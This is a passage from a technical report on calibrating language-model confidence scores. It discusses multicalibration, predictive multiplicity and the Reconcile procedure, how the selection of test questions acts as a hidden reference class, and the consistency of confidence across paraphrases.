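| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

The basic algorithm did worse than the single adjustment on all six sets. It is guaranteed to lower the Brier score on the data it corrects, but not on new questions, and Detommaso and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting. Their improved version makes corrections on larger groups, such as all answers in a class with confidence of at most 0.6, and stops when the score on separate validation data no longer improves. It matched or beat the single adjustment on all six sets, but never by more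 than 0.004. Most of the improvement over the uncorrected scores therefore came from ordinary calibration.

Multicalibration should help more with errors inside particular classes, and Detommaso and colleagues measured these for 16 topics in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. This time the classes were categories assigned by a language model. For law, multicalibration reduced the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.126 to 0.009, so a typical gap shrank from about 36 percentage points to 9. The improved algorithm had a smaller error than the single adjustment on every topic, but often only slightly. For law, the single adjustment reduced the figure to 0.010. Another ordinary method, which corrects each confidence level separately, did better than multicalibration on four topics, including religion and political science.

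Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, avoid overlapping classes by putting each question and its answer in exactly one group. They require calibration within every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p, group = s) = p.

Manggala and colleagues formed the groups by using DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each question-and-answer pair into 768 numbers. They then split the collection repeatedly, using one of the numbers each time, so that similar pairs tended to end up together. The simplest version of their method replaces a model's stated confidence with the share of correct answers among earlier cases in the same group with similar confidence. The best version first fits a statistical model that supplements the data in groups that have little with information from the other groups.

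Manggala and colleagues tested two models, Mistral and Gemma, with two ways of asking for confidence. On MMLU, the average gap within groups was 0.53 to 0.64 for the stated confidences and 0.15 to 0.18 after the best version of their method. Ordinary binning, which ignores the groups, left gaps of 0.35 to 0.39. This comparison favors the new method because it measures errors on the kind of groups the method was built to correct. A fairer test is whether the scores help a system decide which answers to withhold. For this, they measured the accuracy of the answers above a confidence threshold and averaged it over many thresholds. Their best version did better than the stated confidences in three of the four MMLU comparisons and equally well in the other. The largest gain was from 0.255 to 0.306.

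The amount of data limits the number of groups. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 answers for each combination of group and confidence level if there are 1,000 labeled answers, which allows three combinations, and about 500 if there are 20,000, which allows 40. Even with 20,000 answers, the Swahili question about gallium would get the same confidence as hundreds of other questions. How DistilBERT represents text would determine whether those were mostly about metals or mostly in Swahili.

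## When two well-calibrated models disagree about the same case

Two developers can each calibrate a confidence score and still disagree about the gallium answer. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets half of them right. One developer's forecaster uses only the question's subject, and gives 0.7 to chemistry answers and 0.3 to history answers. The other's uses only the language, and gives 0.7 to English answers and 0.3 to Swahili answers. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated on the 1,000 answers, and both have a Brier score of 0.21. But the subject forecaster gives the Swahili answer about gallium a confidence of 0.7, and the language forecaster gives it 0.3.

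### How often good models disagree

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) use the term "predictive multiplicity" for when several models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions about individual cases. Their simplest example has 100 cases with two yes/no features, 25 cases for each combination, and a positive outcome whenever exactly one feature is present. A classifier that separates the cases with a straight line can get at most 75 right. Four such classifiers reach 75, each misclassifying a different combination. Any two of them conflict on 50 cases, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one.

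The effect can be large in real data too. In ProPublica's records of criminal defendants, Marx and colleagues found a model that was 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it about more than 17% of the defendants. For 44% of defendants, the prediction depended on which of the models this close to the best was used.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) measured how much probability estimates differ between the best model and others that are nearly as good. In data on breast cancer, 35.3% of the best model's risk estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points from those of at least one other model. But no single model differed that much on more than 3.6% of the estimates, because different models differed from the best one on different patients.

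Someone who is refused a loan might reasonably ask why the lender used this model and not an equally accurate one that would have approved it. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) calls this a "crisis in justifiability", since the deciding factor may have been a developer's choice of features or the random numbers that started the training. Doctors face a similar choice. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Chang and colleagues treat choosing between such models as equivalent to choosing a reference class. The two forecasters for the gallium answer fit that description, since one uses the answer's subject and the other uses its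 language.

### The Reconcile procedure

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose using the disagreement itself as evidence. Their procedure, Reconcile, takes two models and a set of cases with known outcomes, which neither developer may have used for training. It then works as follows:

1. Collect the cases where the two forecasts differ by more than a tolerance ε. Stop if these make up less than a chosen share α of all cases.
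2. Split them into the cases where one model's forecast is higher and the cases where the other's is.
3. In each part, compare each model's average forecast with the share of positive outcomes.
4. Find the model and the part with the largest failure, measured as the part's share of all cases times the squared gap between forecast and outcomes. Add the gap to all of that model's forecasts in that part.
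5. Go back to step 1.

At least one model must fail in step 3. If one model's forecasts are more than 0.1 higher than the other's in every case in a part, its average there is also more than 0.1 higher. The share of positive outcomes in that part therefore cannot be within 0.05 of both averages.

The split in step 2 matters because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. The subject forecaster gives higher probabilities on Swahili chemistry, and the language forecaster gives higher ones on English history. If there are 100 answers of each kind, both forecasters average 0.5 over the 200 disputed answers, so comparing those averages would show no disagreement.

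Each correction works as in multicalibration and lowers the model's Brier score by the size of the failure. But Reconcile gets its classes from the disagreement between the models instead of from a list.

### Two rounds with the gallium answer

Suppose the 1,000 answers divide as in the table. The developers choose a tolerance of 0.1 and want the models to disagree on fewer than 5% of answers.

| Kind of question | Answers | Correct | Subject forecaster | Language forecaster |
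|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, chemistry | 400 | 72.5% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| English, history | 100 | 60% | 0.3, then 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Swahili, chemistry | 100 | 60% | 0.7 | 0.3, then 0.6 |
| Swahili, history | 400 | 22.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At the start, the forecasters disagree on 20% of the answers. On Swahili chemistry, the subject forecaster is 0.1 too high and the language forecaster is 0.3 too low. The size of the language forecaster's failure there is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The subject forecaster's failure on English history is the same size, so either correction can come first.

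Round 1 raises the language forecaster's confidence in the Swahili chemistry answers from 0.3 to 0.6, and its Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.201. The forecasters now differ by 0.1 on these answers, which is within the tolerance. Round 2 does the same for the subject forecaster on English history, and the procedure stops.

The gallium answer now has confidences of 0.7 and 0.6 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. The disagreement led the developers to check Swahili chemistry separately, which neither had thought to do. This worked only because the test included Swahili chemistry questions, unlike the test in the original gallium example.

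### What the theorem guarantees

Roth and colleagues prove that Reconcile always stops. If B₁ and B₂ are the models' Brier scores at the start, then

number of rounds ≤ 16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²).

When the procedure stops, the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the cases, and neither has a worse Brier score than before. As long as they differ by more than ε on at least a share α, one of the two parts of this disagreement contains at least α/2 of all cases, and one model is off by at least ε/2 on average there. Correcting that model would lower its Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8, though rounding the correction can remove up to half of this improvement. Because a Brier score cannot fall below zero, the procedure must eventually stop, as it does in multicalibration.

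These guarantees also hold for data from a sample, with an extra margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much detail they use, even if they use a description of every molecule in a patient's body.

As an illustration, Roth and Tolbert calculated in 2025 that if both models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points should bring them within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. These figures leave out large constant factors. With those factors included, the 2023 theorem allows up to 25,600 rounds. Its explicit data bound, which does not assume accurate starting models, comes to about a billion data points for agreement on only 90% of cases.

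The procedure is much faster in practice than these bounds suggest. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting income and reoffending. Every run ended within seven rounds, although the theorem allowed at least 344. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all runs, and both models generally became more accurate. But the tolerance was 0.2, so forecasts of 0.35 and 0.5 for the same person would have counted as agreement.

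### Does scale reduce the reference class problem?

Roth and Tolbert use the theorem to distinguish two versions of the reference class problem. The individual problem concerns one forecast about one case, such as whether Alfred paid at the rodeo. The problem at scale would arise if two models matched the data on every class anyone had checked and still disagreed substantially about many people. Roth and Tolbert accept that the individual problem remains, but they argue that arbitrary individual forecasts do not add up to the problem at scale, because many disagreements provide the data to correct at least one of the models.

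The argument works well for an institution that makes many forecasts. A hospital whose two models disagree about which patients will need readmission does not have to choose between them arbitrarily. It can look at what happened to the disputed patients and improve at least one model, but it must be willing to use the improved model. In the example with 100 cases, a rule that looks up each combination of features gets every case right, but it is not a straight line. Reconcile's corrections can also take a model outside its original type, and a lender committed to a simple scorecard might not accept them.

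The models may still disagree about the case at hand. Roth and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of Kasey, a man among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models differ. They answer that such people are few enough for an institution to refer them to a panel of experts or give them the more favorable forecast. For the gallium answer, the equivalent would be to look up the melting point, which is sensible but makes both confidence scores unnecessary.

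There may also be more people in Kasey's position than a comparison of two models suggests. With the settings that Behzad and colleagues used, Reconcile would make no corrections if it compared the best breast cancer model with any one of its competitors, because they differ by 20 points or more on at most 3.6% of patients. Yet for more than a third of patients, at least one competitor gives a very different risk. Lowering α would catch disagreements that affect fewer patients, and more data might rule out some of the competitors, but the amount of data the theorem requires grows roughly with 1/α³. Roth and Tolbert's thesis therefore holds more clearly for any two models than for everyone who might object to a forecast.

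Combining several models raises another difficulty, because the result depends on the order in which they are combined. On one set of income data, Behzad and colleagues got a squared error of 0.155 with one order and 0.146 with another. Reconciling the two results would make them agree on most cases, but it would still not give every person a unique probability.

Forecasts that agree can still be wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 100 Swahili chemistry questions were about metals, and the language model got all of those right and the other 40 wrong. The reconciled confidences of 0.6 and 0.7 would be far too low for answers about metals, including the one about gallium. Reconcile would not detect this, because the two forecasters agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin develop a variant of the procedure in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) and note that it misses errors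 the models share. They add a step that corrects each model using the outcomes of the most similar cases, which again requires choosing a reference class.

The guarantee also depends on where the cases came from. If 4% of the test questions are in Swahili, two models could disagree about all of those questions and still meet a 95% standard. The guarantee would be worthless to someone who asks questions only in Swahili. The heart disease scores raise a related problem, because researchers developed them on different sets of patients. Doctors would have to agree on whose outcomes to use before reconciling the scores.

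### Two language models and one question

Reconcile needs two forecasts of the same event, and two language models may not provide them. If one model gives gallium's melting point as 29.8 °C and another gives 32.1 °C, each with a confidence of 0.7, the confidences are about different claims. At most one answer is right, so two confidences that sum to 1.4 cannot both be probabilities from one consistent set of beliefs. A developer could solve this by having both models rate the same proposed answer, but would also have to keep the prompt the same, since Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can greatly change its token score.

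Reconcile does not appear to have any published tests on language models' confidence scores. Behzad and colleagues argue that the type of data should not matter because the procedure uses only forecasts and outcomes. This is plausible, but their own experiments used only tables of data. A different method with a similar name, ReConcile, has language models discuss a question. In the version that *BAMO at SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024) describes, three models see one another's answers, reasoning and confidence scores, and then answer again. After two rounds, the answer with the highest total confidence wins. This can produce agreement, but no step checks the models against known outcomes, so a wrong answer can win if the models are confident in it.

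*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) used eight language models and 6,000 questions to measure how well agreement between models indicates that an answer is right. In one version, a program accepted a model's answer only if the model gave the same answer to a differently worded prompt and a model from another family agreed. The program accepted 70% of the answers, but these included 16% of all the models' errors. The models were wrong 23.6% of the time overall, so roughly 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. Agreement was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but models from different families still made some of the same mistakes.

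When the answers differed, Chejarla's program kept the original model's answer, recorded the lowest of the stated confidences, and referred the question for review. This is a cautious rule for deciding when to ask for help, but it does not estimate the probability that the answer is right. For the Swahili chemistry answers in the table, taking the lower of the two original confidences would give 0.3 and averaging them would give 0.5. Both are too low, since 60% of the answers were correct.

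Someone who gets confidences of 0.3 and 0.7 for the same answer cannot tell from the numbers alone which is more accurate. A developer with a record of past answers could find those that one model rated near 0.3 and the other near 0.7, and report what share of them were right. That share would be a better guide than either rating for a person who knows only the two ratings and whose questions resemble those in the record. It would still be the success rate of a reference class, defined here by the pair of ratings.

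## The test questions as a hidden reference class

A calibration result, like any record of past answers, helps only people whose questions resemble the ones tested. A model is calibrated over a question distribution, which means a population of questions and a way of drawing from it, but people often say that a model "is calibrated" without naming the distribution. A model that is perfectly calibrated on one distribution can look badly overconfident on another, even though its confidence score for each question stays the same.

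### Keeping the questions an earlier model missed

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 900 right. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 questions that an earlier model missed. The two models tend to make the same mistakes, so these 200 include 80 of the newer model's 100 errors.

| Questions | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence |
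|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Earlier model wrong | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.9 |
| Earlier model right | 800 | 780 | 97.5% | 0.9 |

The model is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the harder test, and underconfident by 7.5 points on the questions that the researcher threw out. How far a filter moves the accuracy depends on how much more often it keeps wrong answers than right ones:

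odds of a correct answer after filtering = odds before × Pr(kept | correct) / Pr(kept | wrong).

Here the filter keeps 120 of the 900 correct answers and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. This divides the odds of a correct answer by six, from 9 to 1.5, so the probability falls to 0.6. If the filter did the same at other confidence levels, the remaining answers with a confidence of 0.5 would be right only 14% of the time, and those with a confidence of 0.99 would be right 94% of the time.

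Choosing test questions at random does not change, on average, how accurate the model is at a given confidence level. Neither does choosing the questions on which it is most confident, because calibration compares answers that have the same confidence. But if a researcher kept only the questions that the model gets wrong, its accuracy would be zero at every confidence level, and it would be calibrated only if its confidence were always 0.

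### Students and German cities

By 1991, psychologists had found in many experiments that people are overconfident about their general knowledge. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that this was largely due to how the questions were chosen. They knew of no study that had defined a class of general-knowledge questions and drawn from it at random. Test writers prefer questions that are hard or misleading. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone wrongly picks New York, but they would be unlikely to ask about Berlin and Rome.

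According to the researchers' theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top national league. Among pairs of large West German cities where this clue applied, the city with the team was larger 91% of the time. People learn such frequencies from experience, so they choose the city with the team and feel about 91% confident. They will be well calibrated if the tester picks pairs at random. But if the tester favors pairs in which the city with the team is smaller, they will be right less often and just as confident, because they can't tell from a single question how the tester chose it.

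Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the second, they took the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

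| | General knowledge | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Correct when 100% confident | 72.4% | 90.8% |
| Estimated number correct out of 50 | about 1 too low | about 9 too low |

Overconfidence was 13.8 points on the general-knowledge questions and disappeared on the questions about randomly drawn cities. Warning half the students about overconfidence made no difference to their confidence ratings. Students' estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly were nearly right for general knowledge but far too low for the cities. One student estimated 28 correct answers in the first block of city questions and had 40.

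Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by a change of reference class. People base their confidence in one answer on what they know about German cities, but they base their estimate of the total on how they have done in similar tests, which usually contain tricky questions. Another possible explanation is that the students assumed they get about half the questions right on any test, which happened to be true for general knowledge. The figures imply that they estimated about 25 correct answers out of 50 for general knowledge and about 27 for the cities, when the actual numbers were about 26 and 36.

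A second experiment, with 97 new students, makes that explanation less likely. The students estimated that they had got 52.0% of the general-knowledge questions and 63.5% of the city questions right. They actually got 56.2% and 75.3% right, so their estimates were higher for the set on which they did better. Their average confidence was 71.6% and 78.1%, so overconfidence again largely disappeared on the city questions.

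This time the researchers had told the students that X% of the answers they rated X% should be correct. Yet 67 of the students later estimated that some of the answers they had rated 100% were wrong. In interviews, most said that they were certain of each single answer. They also knew that some of these answers would be wrong, but not which ones.

If the ratings are credences, they are inconsistent with the students' estimates of how many answers they got right. A person's credences in 50 answers must add up to the number they expect to get right, so someone who is certain of every answer must expect a perfect score. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that a frequentist such as von Mises would see no error, because for him a single answer has no probability. Hájek's account also makes sense of the difference, since the ratings were conditional on the clues and the estimates on being in a test.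 But the students knew about both and should have combined them.

### Was it the sampling or the difficulty?

The random city pairs were also easier than the general-knowledge questions, and people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Griffin and Tversky used it in 1992 to argue that random sampling had nothing to do with the result. Gigerenzer and colleagues had anticipated a related objection, that the two sets covered different subjects, so they picked out 50 city questions with the same success rates as the general-knowledge ones. They found the same overconfidence on them, which shows that the subject didn't matter. But this check can't separate selection from difficulty, because picking questions by how often people get them wrong is also a filter, like the one that cut the model's accuracy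 from 90% to 60%.

Hoffrage (2011), one of the three, later acknowledged this problem in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* and reported an experiment that avoided it. All the questions concerned pairs from one list of 286 famous people. When 100 students judged which of two people was born first, they were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% when they judged which of the two lived longer. Overconfidence was 3.3 points on the easy questions and 5.2 on the hard ones, so a large change in difficulty had only a small effect on overconfidence when the sampling stayed the same.

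Much of the hard-easy effect may be a statistical artifact. One explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so on questions where accuracy is unusually low, confidence usually falls too, but by less, which looks like overconfidence. On unusually easy questions, confidence rises by less than accuracy, which looks like underconfidence.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) describe two further causes in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. On a scale from 50% to 100%, a rating error can only raise the number given for a pure guess and lower the number given for a certainty. Accuracy is also used twice, to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Luck that raises accuracy therefore makes a test look easier and the person look underconfident.

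So even a perfect judge will show the effect. Suppose each of a person's answers has a 0.7 probability of being right, and the person always states a confidence of 0.7. On a test of 50 questions the expected score is 35, but scores of 31 and 39 are not unusual. A score of 31 makes the test look hard and the person look overconfident by 8 percentage points, while a score of 39 makes the test look easy and the person look underconfident by the same amount.

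Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives the general condition. Across a series of tests,

cov(accuracy, confidence − accuracy) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy).

The right-hand side is negative whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This is true of perfect judges, people who ignore the questions, and almost everyone in between, so we cannot tell from the effect how a person decides how confident to be.

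How the questions are selected still matters after these corrections. Juslin and colleagues reviewed 95 sets of selected questions and 35 sets drawn to represent a defined class. According to Hoffrage's later summaries, average overconfidence was 9 or 10 points on the selected sets and 1 point on the representative ones, and differences in difficulty did not explain the gap. The hard-easy effect nearly vanished once the reviewers allowed for the ends of the scale and the double role of accuracy.

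### Two random samples of American cities

Random sampling needs a class to sample from. The 1991 experiments used cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, a round number, but other cutoffs were possible. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, describe a study in which Austrian students compared US cities drawn at random from two classes, with ten students for each class.

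| Cities with more than | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 inhabitants | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| 400,000 inhabitants | 73.6% | 61.5% | 12.1 points |

The students had heard of a greater share of the larger cities, which probably made them more confident, but their clues were less reliable for those cities. Choosing a familiar city over an unfamiliar one was right for 77.4% of such pairs in the wider class and 69.3% in the narrower one. The accuracy of the football clue for German cities varies even more, from 90% among cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants to 65% among those with more than 300,000.

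The students were either well calibrated about American cities or overconfident by 12 points, depending on the class from which the questions were randomly sampled. Hoffrage and Hertwig point out that a representative sample of one class is always a biased sample of some larger or smaller class. They suggest that people will be calibrated on the class from which they learned their clues, but admit that they don't know how an experimenter could identify that class.

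### Eleven language models and a table of deaths

Language models show a hard-easy effect too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and a school reading test, every model except one small one was underconfident. The average overconfidence of nine points therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers included.

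Cleaning the data changed the mix of questions again. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, which reduced the law school set from 230 to 86. If the hardest questions were the ones that produced garbled or unfinished responses, the remaining test was easier than the original.

To control difficulty directly, the researchers built a task called LifeEval. They tell a model a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses how old the person will be at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers then calculate the probability from US life tables. Suppose the model guesses 82 for a woman of 60, with a margin of five years. The probability that she dies between 77 and 87 is

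p = Σ Sᵢqᵢ, for i from 77 to 87,

where Sᵢ is the probability that a woman of 60 lives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that a woman who reaches that age dies before her next birthday.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the average probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the average probability was 92.0%. The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

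Luck in the scores cannot explain this result, because LifeEval compares confidence with a calculated probability instead of a count of correct answers. Merkle's perfect judge would therefore show no hard-easy effect on it. Michael and colleagues favor regression to the mean as the explanation. The models lower their confidence when the task gets harder, but not by enough.

LifeEval provides a probability for each individual answer, which calibration tests usually lack, but that probability is the frequency in a reference class that the researchers chose. The tables sort Americans by age and sex but not by whether they smoke, which an insurer would also ask. They also apply one year's death rates to all the years a person has left.

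The test is still fair to the models, because they know only the person's age and sex, which is nearly the same information the tables use. It would be unfair to a model that had read the woman's medical file, because LifeEval would count a difference from the table as an error even if the model's probability was better informed.

### One test, many scenarios

A model can also be well calibrated on a whole test but badly calibrated on a recognizable part of it. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited typed decision models, which read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One version of an open model called Laya had to identify what the user wanted in each of 1,000 short requests in Portuguese. After a standard correction, its ECE was 0.045 on the whole test but 0.312 on requests about dates and times.

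Part of that difference comes from the size of the groups. Brom sorted the answers into 15 bins and looked at every scenario with at least 30 requests, so some bins must have held very few answers. If a bin holds two answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, their accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model will have an average gap of 0.29 between confidence and accuracy. A commercial model called Jev had smaller errors on the same requests, with an ECE of 0.020 overall and 0.077 in its worst scenario.

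Multicalibration could reduce such errors in the scenarios on a developer's list, but other features of the questions also matter. Each request in the audit came with one correct option and four wrong ones. Brom first drew the wrong options from all the other kinds of request. Keeping the same requests but choosing wrong options closer to the right one lowered Jev's accuracy by about four points, and that of the Laya models without extra training by 12 to 20 points.

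Changing the language had a large effect too. Brom used English requests to choose a confidence threshold for Jev, aiming for at least 95% of the answers above it to be right. The threshold reliably met that target in only eight of the 51 other languages and regional variants Brom tried.

### Benchmarks built from earlier failures

Developers often test language models on questions filtered in the same way as the 200 questions in the first example. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, excludes proposed questions that leading models of the time could answer. OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, largely from questions that its own earlier models had answered incorrectly. Filtering keeps a benchmark from becoming too easy too soon, but because of it, high confidence and many wrong answers on these questions do not by themselves show that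 a model is overconfident on questions in general.

Comparisons between models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a third model also answers the 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 right, but only 40 of its 100 errors are among the 200 questions that the earlier model missed. It then gets 160 of those 200 (80%) right. Its overconfidence on the filtered test is 10 points, compared with 30 for the second model, although both are perfectly calibrated on the full set. Someone who saw only the filtered results would conclude that the third model was better calibrated, but the difference arises only because its errors overlap less with those of the model used for filtering.

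Open problems in mathematics are an extreme case, because everyone who has tried them has failed. ChatGPT's estimates in Khaitan and colleagues' test were overconfident for open problems, though they might have been reasonable for a wider class of statements that look equally tractable, including many that somebody has already proved. This is a weak defense, because the task was to choose open conjectures and the model could have lowered its estimates to reflect that.

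The same reasoning applies to any filter a model can detect. In the first example, a model should have given its answer a confidence of 0.6 if it had information that the earlier model had missed the question, and 0.9 otherwise.

### Whose questions?

Sampling the questions that people actually ask would avoid relying on a benchmark's makers to choose them. The psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose ideas lie behind the 1991 experiments, did something similar in the early 1940s. An experimenter accompanied a student on the Berkeley campus and elsewhere, stopped her at random moments, and had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, so the questions came from her daily life rather than from the experimenter. Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest this method as one way to find the right reference class.

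For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a random sample of its users' questions. If a company wants to know how often its model misleads people, this sample is a better reference class than a benchmark. Brom concludes that developers should check their thresholds on data like the traffic they expect. But somebody must grade the answers, and leaving out questions that are hard to grade filters the sample again.

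A sample of traffic also gives the most weight to the people who ask the most questions. Suppose one programmer asks 900 questions and 100 other people ask one each. The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It gets 95% of the programmer's questions right and 45% of the other people's, which makes 900 correct answers out of 1,000. The model is perfectly calibrated over its traffic, but for 100 of its 101 users, taken together, it is right less than half the time.

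Some users also filter their questions, as the researcher did with the earlier model, by trying a search engine or a cheaper model first and turning to a stronger model only when that fails. If the numbers are the same as in that example, these users should expect answers with a confidence of 0.9 to be right 60% of the time, while someone who takes every question straight to the stronger model should expect 90%. The filtered test is more relevant for users who try other sources first. Both kinds of user may type the same words, and the model can't tell them apart unless they mention what they have already tried.

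For the gallium question, a developer could measure calibration over all its traffic, over questions in Swahili, or over this person's earlier questions. Those earlier questions would reflect the person's language, interests and habit of looking things up first, but there may be only a few dozen of them, and perhaps none about chemistry.

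## Rewording and what counts as the same question

This report has so far treated the gallium question as one question, but people can word it in many ways. One person types "What is the melting point of gallium?" and another types "At what temperature does gallium melt?" Suppose a model answers 29.8 °C both times, with a confidence of 0.9 after the first wording and 0.6 after the second. The answer is the same, so it is equally likely to be right both times, yet the model can be perfectly calibrated on each wording.

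Suppose a developer asks a model about the melting points of 1,000 substances, using both wordings for each. The model gives the same answer to both wordings of a question, and its confidence is always 0.9 or 0.6.

| Confidence, first wording | Confidence, second wording | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 250 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 250 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 250 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 250 | 40% |

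When 1,000 questions are asked in the first wording, the model gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.9, and 450 of them are right. It gives the other 500 with a confidence of 0.6, and 300 are right. The totals for the second wording are the same, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero for each wording and for all 2,000 answers together. But for half of the questions, the model's confidence differs by 0.3 between the two wordings.

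A calibration test doesn't detect this because it groups answers by confidence without comparing the two versions of a question. A developer who compares them will find the conflict, much as the Reconcile procedure finds disagreements between two models. On questions where the model's confidence is 0.9 for one version and 0.6 for the other, it is right 80% of the time, so the first confidence is too high and the second too low.

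Paraphrase invariance requires a model to give the same confidence to wordings that ask the same thing. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write such requirements as f(g(x)) = f(x), where g rewords the input x and f is the model's output. Negating a claim should change the confidence to match, so a model that gives 0.9 to the claim that gallium melts below 30 °C should give 0.1 to the claim that it does not. Pres and colleagues argue that developers miss failures of both kinds because they train and score models on one input at a time.

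### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

A model that gives 0.5 to every claim is paraphrase invariant and passes the negation test too, so consistency alone is worth little. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, therefore test for consistency together with the ability to tell answers apart. They write f(y, x, t) for the confidence that a method gives to answer y, after question x and an instruction t such as "answer the question". For a small tolerance ε, they define three properties:

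- **Robustness:** the same answer gets confidences within ε of each other after any two equivalent instructions.
- **Stability:** two answers with the same meaning, such as "1869" and "It opened in 1869", get confidences within ε of each other.
- **Sensitivity:** two answers with different meanings get confidences more than ε apart.

The robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidences across instructions, averaged over all questions. Stability is calculated in the same way, using equivalent answers from ten that the model generates to one prompt. Sensitivity measures how much further apart the confidences are between the most common answer and the rarest one than between different versions of the most common answer.

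A simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each shows why they wanted these scores. Every question has a difficulty d between 0 and 1, and each of its answers is right with probability 1 − d.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 − d for every answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
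| 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The method that always gives 0.5 has almost no calibration error and perfect stability, but its Brier score is poor. The flaw in the method that gives 1 − d is harder to detect, because that method has a good Brier score and, in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, ranks the right one higher 83% of the time. But its confidence depends only on the question. If it rated the gallium question easy, with d = 0.1, it would give 0.9 to both 29.8 °C and 32.1 °C, although at most one can be right.

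Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. The table gives averages over the models for five of the methods on one dataset, PopQA. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether its answer will be right.

| Method | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
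|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges the answer | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probe that reads question and answer | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
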